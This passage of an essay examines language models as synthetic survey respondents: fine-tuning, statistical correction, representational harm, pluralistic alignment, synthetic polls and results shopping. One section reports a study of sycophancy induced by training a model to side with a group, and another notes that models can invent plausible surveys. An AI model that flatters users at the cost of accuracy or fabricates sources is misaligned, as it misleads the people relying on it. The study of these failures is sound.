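A model also can't learn from survey data what the data leave out. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained six models on target answers from the combined results for Germany or Mexico, and tested them on four other questions. Training on Mexican answers moved the models' average for Mexico 0.038 closer to the survey's on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' overall score for reproducing groups within Mexico, which includes how those groups differ, fell by 0.010. The training data contained one target per question for the whole country, so they couldn't show how older Mexicans differ from younger ones.

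These experiments support the fourth view for American groups on ordinary opinion questions, where training on one set of surveys improves answers to another. They give much less reason to expect that survey data can correct answers about groups within other countries, or answers to questions about behaviour. None of these studies measured how much text each group had written, which a proper test of the second view would need.

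### Members' writing against a persona prompt

If the corpus lacks members' own views, the obvious remedy is to add them. OpinionGPT does this with a separate add-on to a small model, Phi-3, for each group. Each add-on is trained on answers from a Reddit forum where that group replies to questions, such as r/AskAGerman. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares OpinionGPT with Phi-3 given a persona prompt, for ten groups and 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

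For eight of the ten groups, training on the forums brought the answer shares closer to the survey than the persona prompt did. The training also made the answers more varied, often more so than people's, while the persona prompt made them less varied than the unprompted model's.

The persona prompt, however, came closer than OpinionGPT to reproducing the links between questions. The researchers measured which answers rise and fall together across the ten groups, and compared this pattern with the survey's. The correlation with the survey's pattern was 0.16 for the persona prompt and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, while two random halves of the survey had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. Separate training may let OpinionGPT's groups differ in ways that real groups don't, whereas a persona prompt draws every group from one model. Both correlations are too low for a campaigner to use either method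 to learn which opinions go together.

### Training a model to take a group's side

Some developers want an assistant that speaks for a group rather than reproducing its divisions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether building such an assistant has the side effect of *sycophancy*, in which a model pleases the user at the expense of accuracy.

The researchers defined 13 groups of Americans by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. They used a separate model to turn Pew questions into casual messages from a user and to write replies that each argued for one answer. In each training pair, they ranked a reply arguing for the group's most common answer above a reply arguing for a different one. They used these pairs to train four models for each group. For comparison, they also trained models on the better replies alone, and gave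 the original models a persona prompt.

On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked the named group's answer 29% of the time. A persona prompt raised this only to 30%, copying the better replies raised it to 38%, and training on pairs raised it to 41%. With the same amount of training, models for Democrats improved by 6 percentage points more than models for Republicans, and models for women by 6 points more than models for men.

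The researchers then gave the trained models prompts that named no group. Some were posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Models trained for Republicans reassured these posters less than the original models did in all four cases, and models trained for Democrats reassured them more in three of the four. When a user challenged a correct factual answer, the models for Democrats gave it up less often than before training. So training didn't make the models more sycophantic on every measure, and an average over all seven would hide much of the change.

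The change in reassurance may not be sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a group's opinions about family duty will give different answers about a family quarrel, whether or not it tends to flatter the person who wrote about it. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between groups could come from random variation between training runs.

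This method certainly loses the minority's views. In an Orrin version of the training set, the reply in favour of opening the shops would be the better one in every pair, and the model would learn nothing from the 4,000 members who disagree.

### Measuring the error with a small sample

Statisticians can use a model's predictions without repairing the model. Suppose the polling firm has a list of 10,000 Orrin members with their ages, jobs and neighbourhoods. It has a model predict each member's answer about the shops, and 70% of the predictions are "support". The firm then interviews 200 members chosen at random. Of these, 56% support opening the shops, although the model predicted 68% for the same 200 people. The model was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is

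70% + (56% − 68%) = 58%

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. The interviews alone would have given 56%. The extra two points are the difference between the model's figures for the whole list (70%) and for the 200 (68%), which suggests that the sample had slightly too few of the kinds of member who tend to be in favour.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

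Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Here f is the model's prediction for a person, Y is the person's real answer, N is the number of predictions and n is the number of interviews. With 10,000 predictions, the first part alone would give a margin of error below one point. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part, which depends on the 200 people, so another million synthetic answers would hardly reduce the margin of error.

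The correction improves on the interviews alone when this total is smaller than Var(Y)/n. Whether it is smaller depends on how many individuals the model gets wrong, which can't be determined from the overall percentages. In every row below, the model predicts that 68% of the 200 support opening the shops, and 56% actually do.

| People the model got wrong | Corrected estimate | As precise as interviewing |
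|---|---|---|
| 32 of 200 | 58% ± 5.4 | 329 people |
| 72 of 200 | 58% ± 8.2 | 141 people |
| 96 of 200 (no better than chance) | 58% ± 9.5 | 105 people |
| No model used | 56% ± 6.9 | 200 people |

The model has to be right about nearly three quarters of the 200 before the correction is worth making. In the second and third rows, the firm would have done better to ignore the model.

As a compromise, the firm can give the model's predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1, so that the estimate becomes 56% + λ × (70% − 68%), and choose the weight that makes the variance smallest. In the second row that weight is about 0.27, which makes the estimate as precise as one from interviewing 214 people. In the third row the best weight is zero.

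A model that gives the same answer for everyone adds nothing to the survey estimate, even if that answer is accurate. If it predicts "support" for all 10,000 members and all 200 in the sample, the two figures cancel and the estimate is 56% again. The correction helps only if the model predicts which members are more likely to be in favour.

### How much the correction gains in practice

Krsteski and colleagues applied the correction to the diet survey and two Pew questions, using 100 human answers. Without it, the average error ranged from 35% to 86% across the different ways of prompting and training. With the best weights, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. In every case, giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise than using the 100 answers alone.

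The corrected estimates relied mainly on the 100 people's answers, since the best weights for the model's answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3. The gain in precision over using the human answers alone averaged 1% to 7%, depending on the method, and was 14% at most. When the researchers split 1,000 human answers to the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The same person's answer can't be used for both, because a model will look more accurate on people it has trained on.

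Results on a larger scale are similar. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using census data for more than three million people. Adding language models' predictions improved estimates of an average only as much as surveying less than 3% more people would. Predictions from ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys helped as much as surveying 7% to 12% more people. For the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, the gain from the language model was equivalent to about 100 more interviews.

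Language models are more useful when a question is new and no earlier answers exist. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers, and better than one trained on 100. A firm with several new questions also has to decide how many interviews to conduct for each before it has any answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses this problem.

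### Small groups and changing opinions

If 20 of the firm's 200 interviews come from one neighbourhood, the margin of error there is about 17 points even with the good model in the first row of the table. The firm could subtract the overall error of 12 points from every neighbourhood's figure, but this works only if the model is wrong by the same amount everywhere. On the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues found that one correction for everybody reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning also needs enough people. *Learning from Convenience Samples* reports that small models fine-tuned on unrepresentative groups, such as students, predicted votes for German parties better than GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The advantage shrank when the training sets became very small.

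Both methods also assume that the interviews are recent. Suppose the Orrin council drops its teaching against trade, and support for opening the shops rises to 75%. A model fine-tuned on last year's interviews will still give last year's split, and a correction that reuses last year's 12-point error will again turn the model's 70% into 58%. Two hundred new interviews would bring the estimate close to 75%. But if the council's decision also changed which members are in favour, the model's predictions about individuals would be less accurate and the margin of error would grow.

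Fresh data can be more useful than a better model even when nothing dramatic has happened. Imam tested the European model on survey results collected after the release of the model it was built on. The European model's error was 0.046, while a method that used no language model had an error of 0.041. That method took the new national figure and added each group's last published difference from the national figure.

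## Who is misrepresented, and what a fair answer would be

A nurse who schedules operations at the town's hospital asks a language model what Orrin members believe about medical treatment on the day of rest. Suppose 80% of the 10,000 members accept any treatment on that day, 15% accept only urgent treatment, and 5% refuse all treatment.

A model can misrepresent the Fellowship by being less accurate about it than about larger churches. It can also describe the majority correctly but leave out the 2,000 members who disagree, or repeat what newspapers have written about the Fellowship as if a member were speaking. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, since a model that was equally accurate about every church's majority could still leave out the minorities.

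Researchers call the damage from such portrayals *representational harm*. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides it into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and separates what a system does from the effect on people. In the nurse's case, the model leaves out the 500 members who refuse treatment. One of them is harmed later if the hospital books her for the day of rest and she loses her place on the waiting list. Most of the evidence is about what models do. *Necessary for What?*, for example, measured errors in estimates about groups, but not how researchers act on the errors or how the groups experience them.

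Whether an omission counts as erasure depends on the definition. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) compares several. One covers the omission of a social group's language and experiences, and another covers inadequate representation of a group's members. A reply that gives only the majority view still names the Fellowship, so it may count as erasure only under the second definition.

### Equal average error, unequal harm

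Models are less accurate about some groups than others, as Pew found with its digital twins. Requiring the same average error for every group isn't enough to fix this.

Suppose the town asks a model what share of each church's members would use each of ten new services, such as a bus route or an evening clinic. The two churches are the same size, and the true figure is 50% for every service in both. The model is wrong by 10 points every time. The town then divides $900,000 between the churches' neighbourhoods in proportion to the total demand the model predicts.

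| | Orrin Fellowship | Tarn Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for five services | 60% | 40% |
| Estimates for the other five | 40% | 40% |
| Average size of the error | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average error, counting direction | 0 | −10 points |
| Share of the budget | $500,000 | $400,000 |

With accurate estimates, each neighbourhood would get $450,000. The errors about Orrin members cancel out in the total, while those about Tarn members are all in the same direction and cost them $50,000. A researcher who checks only the average size of the errors, or the total variation distance, will find the model equally accurate for both churches. Reporting the direction of the errors for each group would reveal the difference.

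Errors of the same size can also have different consequences. If the nurse wrongly expects a patient to refuse treatment on the day of rest, the hospital may leave an operating room empty. If she wrongly expects the patient to accept, the patient may have to choose between her health and her religion.

### How readers understand "Orrin members accept treatment"

A model might tell the nurse that "Orrin members accept medical treatment on the day of rest". Linguists call this a *generic*, a statement about a category without a number or a word such as "some" or "most". Generics can seem true despite many exceptions. For example, most people accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it.

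*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Cimpian and colleagues on invented animals. People who read that "lorches have purple feathers" gave an average estimate of about 95% for the share of lorches that had them. Other people were told what percentage had purple feathers, from 10% to 90%, and judged whether the same sentence was true. The percentages at which they accepted it averaged about 70%. Someone who accepted the sentence at 50%, 70% and 90% but rejected it at 10% and 30% would have that average. So a writer can use a generic sentence like this one for something true of half a group, and readers will take it to be true of nearly everyone.

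Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 213 American adults, adding invented groups of people and sentences such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap was about as large for people as for animals. In a separate test without generics, participants expected the human groups to be more varied than the animals, but this didn't make them read generics about people more cautiously.

If the nurse reads the model's sentence the same way, she will expect about 500 members to object to some treatment, when the real number is 2,000. However, the experiments described traits and habits rather than beliefs, and they used unfamiliar groups, so a nurse who has treated Orrin patients might be harder to mislead.

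Models may make the problem worse, because some of them also interpret generics broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. One five-point scale measured how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with people without advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 rated generic conclusions 0.25 points higher, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower. When asked how to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose a generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people, while DeepSeek usually preferred "this study suggests".

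Models seem less likely to accept generics that resemble stereotypes. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports that all twelve models tested rejected generalisations about people more often than a rule for predicting acceptance would suggest. They accepted that most engineers are male but rejected "engineers are male" as inaccurate. Neither study tested how models describe a group's beliefs, so we don't know how often they would use a generic in reply to the nurse.

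### Speaking for a group without its permission

Even an accurate description raises the question of who may speak for a group. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for others, particularly those less privileged than the speaker. She allows speaking for others, but asks speakers to examine their motives, consider how their own position affects what they say, stay accountable to the people they describe, and look at the effects of their words. Accountability is difficult with a language model because Orrin members don't see what it tells the nurse and so can't correct it.

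People have similar trouble with human spokespeople they didn't choose. In *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview about a 2024 book, Salkin warns that unelected representatives can misdescribe a group or favour some members over others, and that the group can't remove them. Some of these representatives never wanted the role, such as the only Black person in a room when others treat that person as speaking for all Black people. Salkin thinks the audience is responsible for stopping this. Townsend and Lupin examine cases in which people keep treating someone as a group's spokesperson even though neither that person nor the group agrees.

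A persona prompt can create this kind of spokesperson. If a reply begins "As a member of the Orrin Fellowship, I…", the nurse may take it as a member's testimony. But the Fellowship didn't authorise it, and it may resemble an outsider's imitation more than a member's account, as Wang and colleagues found for some groups. A reply that began "According to local newspapers…" might contain the same information, but the nurse would know whose account she was reading.

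A bad description of a group can also affect whether people believe its members. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) uses its title term for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, for example, Marge suspects Ripley of killing Herbert Greenleaf's son, and Greenleaf dismisses this as female intuition. Fricker accepts that people have to rely on stereotypes when they judge strangers quickly, and that some stereotypes are reliable. On this view, the nurse does nothing wrong by expecting most Orrin patients to accept treatment. She would wrong a patient who objected if a prejudice about the Fellowship led her to assume that the patient was only making an excuse.

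An honest mistake based on a misleading reply might not count as testimonial injustice, because Fricker's account requires prejudice. The patient could still be harmed just as much. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the idea to systems that repeat and magnify biased views from their training data. Fricker also describes a form of silencing in which people aren't asked because of prejudice. A researcher who uses synthetic respondents because they think interviewing Orrin members is unnecessary may come close to this.

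### Three standards for a fair answer

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to reflect the fact that people disagree:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has chosen.
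- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

Overton pluralism suits requests for advice. Someone deciding whether to have an operation on the day of rest can compare several positions instead of following whichever one the model generates. Ordinary assistants may already do some of this, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that longer replies typically include a few different perspectives. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues include answers that a significant share of people accept, and suggest a minimum level of support. A minimum of 10% would exclude the 500 members who refuse all treatment.

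The result also depends on whose opinions count. In a town of 50,000 people, those 500 members are 1% of residents but 5% of the Fellowship. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends naming the population whose judgments define success. It also suggests further research on listing the reasonable views within a particular group.

Steerable pluralism is most useful to someone who already knows which viewpoint they need. A patient who refuses treatment on the day of rest may want help planning chemotherapy around that day, and wouldn't benefit from hearing again that most members disagree. But "an Orrin member" is too broad a viewpoint to determine one answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people within a population may disagree, and that broadly defined viewpoints can stereotype people and flatten their differences.

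Distributional pluralism suits simulations of a whole population, such as a trial run of a questionnaire. A researcher who generates 1,000 replies needs about 50 from members who refuse treatment, rather than 333 or none. This standard requires a target population and data on how its opinions divide, but such data often don't exist for open questions. A model that meets the standard also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless the developer excludes them.

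### When the standards conflict

The nurse needs a single reply, but the three standards lead to different ones. A list gives equal space to accepting any treatment, accepting only urgent treatment, and refusing all treatment. A model steered towards a typical member gives the majority view. A model that samples members' opinions gives one of the three views at random, in proportion to how many members hold it. The table compares these replies with a statement of the actual percentages. The distance for the list assumes the nurse takes equal space to mean equal support.

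| Reply | Distance from members' views | Chance that it mentions the 500 who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| List with equal space | 0.47 | 100% |
| Majority view | 0.20 | 0% |
| One view, sampled in proportion | 0 over many replies | 5% |
| Correct percentages | 0 | 100% |

The list gives the smallest group almost seven times the space its numbers warrant. A nurse who took it literally would expect two thirds of Orrin patients to object to some treatment on the day of rest, when only one fifth do. The majority reply comes closer to members' views, although it omits 2,000 members. A developer who tried only to reduce the distance from members' views would therefore choose the majority reply.

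Proportional sampling scores perfectly over many replies, but each nurse may see only one. Four out of five nurses would get the majority view, with no sign that anyone disagreed. One in twenty would be told only that Orrin members refuse all treatment, which is false of 95% of them. A nurse would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the smallest group's view at least once, and the first reply would give her no reason to ask again.

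### Percentages with a source

The replies conflict partly because the first three answer as if they came from Orrin members, whereas the nurse wanted to know what members believe. How members divide is a factual question that a survey can answer. A better reply would be: "In a 2026 survey of 400 Orrin members, 80% accepted any medical treatment on the day of rest, 15% accepted only urgent treatment, and 5% refused all treatment." Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest showing how much support each answer has, to avoid false balance.

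This reply includes every view in the survey without making them look equally common, and it is the same for every nurse. A nurse can check the source to see when the survey took place and whom it included. With 400 randomly chosen members, the margin of error for the smallest group is about two points, so roughly 3% to 7% of members refuse all treatment.

An answer can describe a particular survey without becoming less believable. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, participants thought that findings worded in the past tense applied less widely than findings worded as generics, but rated them slightly more credible. Adding "might" or "the study suggests" made findings less credible, so it may be better to give the result and its source than to add a vague qualification. But the experiment tested scientific conclusions and didn't compare replies with and without percentages.

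A model can invent a plausible survey, so the nurse has to check that the source exists and contains the figures. If the model estimated the percentages itself, it should label them as estimates. Even a real survey may offer only the choices an outsider thought of. If many members would ask an elder before deciding, a questionnaire that offers only "accept", "accept if urgent" and "refuse" will miss this, even if the model reports the results accurately.

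### Groups that surveys seldom reach

Refusing to say what any group believes would let a model avoid these mistakes, but it would most affect groups that surveys seldom reach, since users can look up the opinions of larger groups elsewhere. The nurse would have to rely on her own assumptions about the Fellowship. Refusing could also make a group less visible, which is one of the harms a cautious developer wants to prevent. Salkin similarly argues that because undocumented Americans risk deportation if they speak publicly, outsiders can help by speaking for them, and may even have a duty to.

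This argument is strongest if models know something useful about such groups, but the evidence that they do is weak. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that even small, unrepresentative samples of people were often more accurate than data from language models. Web text and surveys also often miss the same people. *Necessary for What?* leaves out many comparisons involving small groups and combinations of traits because its surveys don't support them. It suggests that models may have learned least about these groups, in which case the flattening it reports would understate the problem for them.

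A rough calculation suggests that even a small survey may be more accurate than a model. If the nurse asked 20 randomly chosen Orrin members whether they accept any treatment on the day of rest, her estimate of the true share, 80%, would be off by about seven percentage points on average. Verasight's digital twins had an average error of roughly 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents, though on different questions. But there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 would include no one who refuses all treatment. People who avoid officials or have no fixed address are also hard to sample randomly.

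The case against refusal therefore supports describing what is known about a small group, but not inventing percentages. For an unsurveyed church, a model could report what the council teaches, describe the different views members have expressed in public, and name the source of each. It could add that it has no survey data on how common these views are, and suggest that the nurse ask each patient before choosing a date.

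## What institutions can and cannot use such answers for

A nurse who doubts what a model tells her about a church's beliefs can ask her patient who belongs to it. Campaigns and companies often use synthetic respondents because asking people takes too long or costs too much, so they may publish the answers or act on them without checking them with real people.

### Documented uses

In March 2026, the American think tank Heartland Forward published a poll on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth whose respondents were simulated people. The company Aaru had built them from demographic and behavioural data. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal money to reduce it. It also reports that 51.1% of Black respondents and 28.8% of White respondents were extremely concerned.

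The release also states that nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. These respondents were simulated and had no such experiences. The figure is a model's estimate of how common the experience is, but it reads like something people reported.

The news outlet Axios covered the release much as it would any other poll, according to 50+1 (2026), a website that averages opinion polls. In July the same Heartland Forward project commissioned a poll of 1,001 real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% thought maternal health needed to improve, and that 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The poll doesn't confirm Aaru's percentages, because its questions were different. A simple guess that about four in five Americans favour help for mothers would also have been close to the poll's results.

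In the 2024 British general election, the polling company Ipsos built five AI personas of undecided voters in close constituencies and showed them speeches, manifestos, debate summaries and statements by local candidates. The local statements had the most effect. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading them, four of the five personas preferred a candidate from a party they hadn't preferred before.

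Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that three of the five AI personas "voted" for the candidate who won their constituency, and treats this as a sign that they mirrored real voting. This is weak evidence, because tossing a coin between the two leading candidates in each constituency would pick at least three of the five winners half the time. Ipsos itself recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

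New Statesman (2026) describes a more ambitious tool, which the company Prime Radiant is developing for a British mayoral election. The tool would use synthetic respondents based on socio-economic data to suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. Few surveys include enough people from one street to check such advice.

None of these accounts records a decision that anyone took because of the simulated answers. The clearest documented effect so far is publicity.

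### What professional bodies require

In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* to reserve the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. Researchers may still use AI-generated responses, but they must label them, explain how they produced them, give the number of human responses, and describe how people checked the AI's work. Heartland Forward's release from three months earlier would not have qualified as a poll under this wording.

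A task force commissioned by AAPOR considers synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people altogether (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). It also suspects that models are least accurate at simulating the groups that cost the most to interview, which are the groups where synthetic respondents would save the most money.

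In a *Nature* essay, *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) accept that there is a real risk that human respondents will be replaced, but note that survey research has adapted to new technology before. The essay presents no new data, and five of its nine authors also served on the AAPOR task force, so it isn't independent support for the task force's conclusions.

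Some organisations go further than the code. Pew vice president Courtney Kennedy said in May that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). 50+1 excludes synthetic results from its averages, including results that mix real and simulated respondents. Averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, whereas simulations often rely on the same text and earlier polls.

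Labels help only if people read them before passing the figures on. In August 2026, an organisation admitted that it had published fake polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared them, according to AAPOR (2026). Those numbers were invented, but synthetic figures can spread the same way. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* notes that pollsters commonly publish very little about their methods, which makes a result without real respondents harder to spot.

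### The 2026 midterm elections

In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns fixed their forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote, so that a model couldn't recall the results. They simulated 1,000 people in each state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol give the probability that each person would vote for each party.

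The table compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

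Much of the difference comes from the lean. Removing it leaves the error that varies from race to race, which is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic respondents and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls. A campaign could not have subtracted the lean in advance, because nobody knows it until the votes are counted.

Verasight's interest in selling human surveys is one reason for caution. Another is that the sample has only 14 races, so some of the gap may be luck. On the other hand, the researchers gave the synthetic forecasts a good deal of help by matching their simulated electorate to the 2024 results and to Pew's figures on party identification.

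Among the synthetic respondents, differences between demographic groups usually ran in the right direction but were too small. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Campaigns might particularly want to know about these groups, since their votes are hard to predict from party loyalty.

An academic test of the same elections leaned the other way, towards the Democrats. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas then went through several steps to decide whether to vote and for whom. They favoured the Democrats more than personas with only demographic traits did. This shift was in the direction of the polls but too large, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points in the national House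 vote, against 8.7 in the polling average.

The two tests can't be compared directly, because one measured its error against Senate results and the other against House polls. Still, two careful teams simulated American voters in the same year, and one simulated electorate was too Republican and the other too Democratic. So a campaign couldn't safely assume that synthetic voters always lean the same way and adjust for it.

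### When a simulation might replace a survey

The best argument for replacing surveys with simulations is that people make most decisions without a survey. A shopkeeper choosing between two signs for the window won't pay for 400 interviews, so the realistic alternative to a simulation is a guess. Surveys can also be inaccurate, as in the Senate races, where the polling averages missed by 6.4 points. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* opposes replacing people but acknowledges that response rates are falling and costs are rising.

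Models can also help predict what will change people's minds. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were on average at least as good as human forecasters', although they tended to be too large. A charity with ten possible appeals could use such predictions to choose which ones to test in a real trial.

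A simulation should beat free alternatives, such as assuming that a group thinks what the country thinks, but Ratto and Chen and colleagues found that models often don't. Simulation may also save little money, since online panels of real people are still fairly cheap, as Rothschild and colleagues point out. Verasight's researchers consider elections arguably the best case for synthetic respondents, but polls still did better there.

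Using a model's answers in place of a survey is easiest to defend when a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, nobody will publish the result, and no survey would otherwise take place. The shopkeeper's sign meets all three conditions. A company choosing which part of the public to target with an expensive campaign does not meet them all, and it may pick the wrong group.

### Simulations as preparation

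A more cautious institution would keep its human research and use models to prepare for it. Before sending out a questionnaire, a researcher can have a model fill it in many times to find confusing questions, or answers that lead to the wrong next page. The model may find these page errors even if it behaves unlike any real person. Researchers can also combine model predictions with human answers and correct the results statistically, though the gains have been small.

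*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, small discussions among invited voters. The rules depend mainly on the group's purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, it needs real people whatever the risk, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, the rules depend on how serious a mistake would be.

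| Use of the result | What the simulation needs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal ideas | A prompt alone, or data about voters | Suggests a shortlist |
| Limited choices that the party can reverse | Data about voters, preferably with a check by real people | Informs the choice |
| Advertising, targeting voters | At least a check by real people | Decides only what to test next |

In an invented example, a party has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters respond most to message A, though they doubt its credibility, and they show little interest in message C. The party then tests the messages it has kept in live groups.

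If real voters would have liked message C, the party won't learn this from the live groups, because it has already dropped that message. Even a low-risk shortlist can therefore lead to a serious mistake. The party could guard against this by including one rejected message, chosen at random, in the live groups.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that, over several elections, a party that gets simulated results within hours may stop running live groups, and its staff may lose the skill of telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. The party couldn't quickly regain that skill when a crisis called for it. They present this as a risk to plan for and don't measure it.

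### Why accuracy may not be enough

Some people would object to synthetic respondents even if the percentages were perfectly accurate, because a survey is one way people tell officials what they think. If the town simulates Orrin members instead of asking them, no member can object to the question or raise a problem the town hadn't considered. Verian, a social research company, argues that synthetic samples can therefore weaken the democratic value of research for public policy, as well as add hidden biases.

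Leaders can also change public opinion by describing it. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public as fact. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that AI can make it harder to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it. If a newspaper reports that most Orrin members want the shops open, a doubtful member may decide the matter is settled. Developers may also train later models on the article.

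This argument is strongest against simulations used as a substitute for hearing from the public. It is much weaker against a clearly labelled forecast, which, like an election forecast, isn't presented as the actual result. The town could use a model to find confusing questions in its consultation on shopping hours or to predict how many members will reply, but it should not count simulated replies as part of the consultation.

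### Picking the answer one wants

Suppose the town's shop owners want to tell the council that most Orrin members support opening on the day of rest. They have access to two models, and can try two wordings of the question and two ways of describing a member. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 set-ups, and they could defend any of them. If each has a 50% chance of showing a majority in favour, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one does is

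1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%

Opponents of opening would have the same chance of finding a majority against it. The eight results would include both answers 99.2% of the time, so both sides could show the council a simulation that supports them. Even if each set-up had only a 20% chance of giving the answer the shop owners want, at least one of the eight would do so 83% of the time.

Real set-ups are not independent, because several may use the same model or similar wording. This usually lowers the chance of finding the wanted answer. But the shop owners can make more than eight attempts, and each one costs very little. Even an honest analyst who gets a surprising result may blame the prompt and rewrite it until the result looks reasonable.

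Cummins measured how much such choices matter by testing 252 set-ups, which combined nine models, several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. Each set-up predicted how 85 real people had answered two psychological questionnaires, one about racial preferences and one about whether people get what they deserve. The set-ups differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, matched the spread of their answers and reproduced the link between the questionnaires. A set-up that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another, so an analyst could also make a favourite set-up look good by choosing which measure to use.

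Cummins then revisited the experiment in which Argyle and colleagues compared how survey answers relate to one another in GPT-3's output and in people's responses. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the set-up, researchers using the same survey could have reported a close match or a poor one.

Political parties have particular reasons to pick whichever simulated answer suits them. Novelli and colleagues note that factions in Britain's Labour Party selectively used and leaked findings from human focus groups to win internal arguments. The researchers expect "results shopping" with simulations, in which someone commissions one after another until a convenient result appears. Live focus groups take weeks to organise, which limits how often anyone can repeat them.

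### A test that needs no survey

An institution can rule out some models before it interviews anyone. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) introduces two inexpensive tests and applies them to nine models. The models answered as men, as women or as an average person, and rated on a six-point scale how harmful various claims were to particular groups. Fact-checkers might want such ratings to decide which false claims to address first, and simulating them would spare people from reading upsetting material.

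To pass the first test, a model's rating for the average person must lie between its ratings for men and for women. If it says men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average cannot be 5. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt on divisive topics such as abortion, and only 12 met this condition for at least 80% of claims. Only two met it for at least 90%. About a fifth of the combinations passed a stricter version, which requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim in a topic.

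The second test compares the models' answers with common-sense expectations. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless, and should differ over claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both. GPT-4 showed almost no difference between men and women on either topic, while all three versions of GPT-3.5 showed a difference on both.

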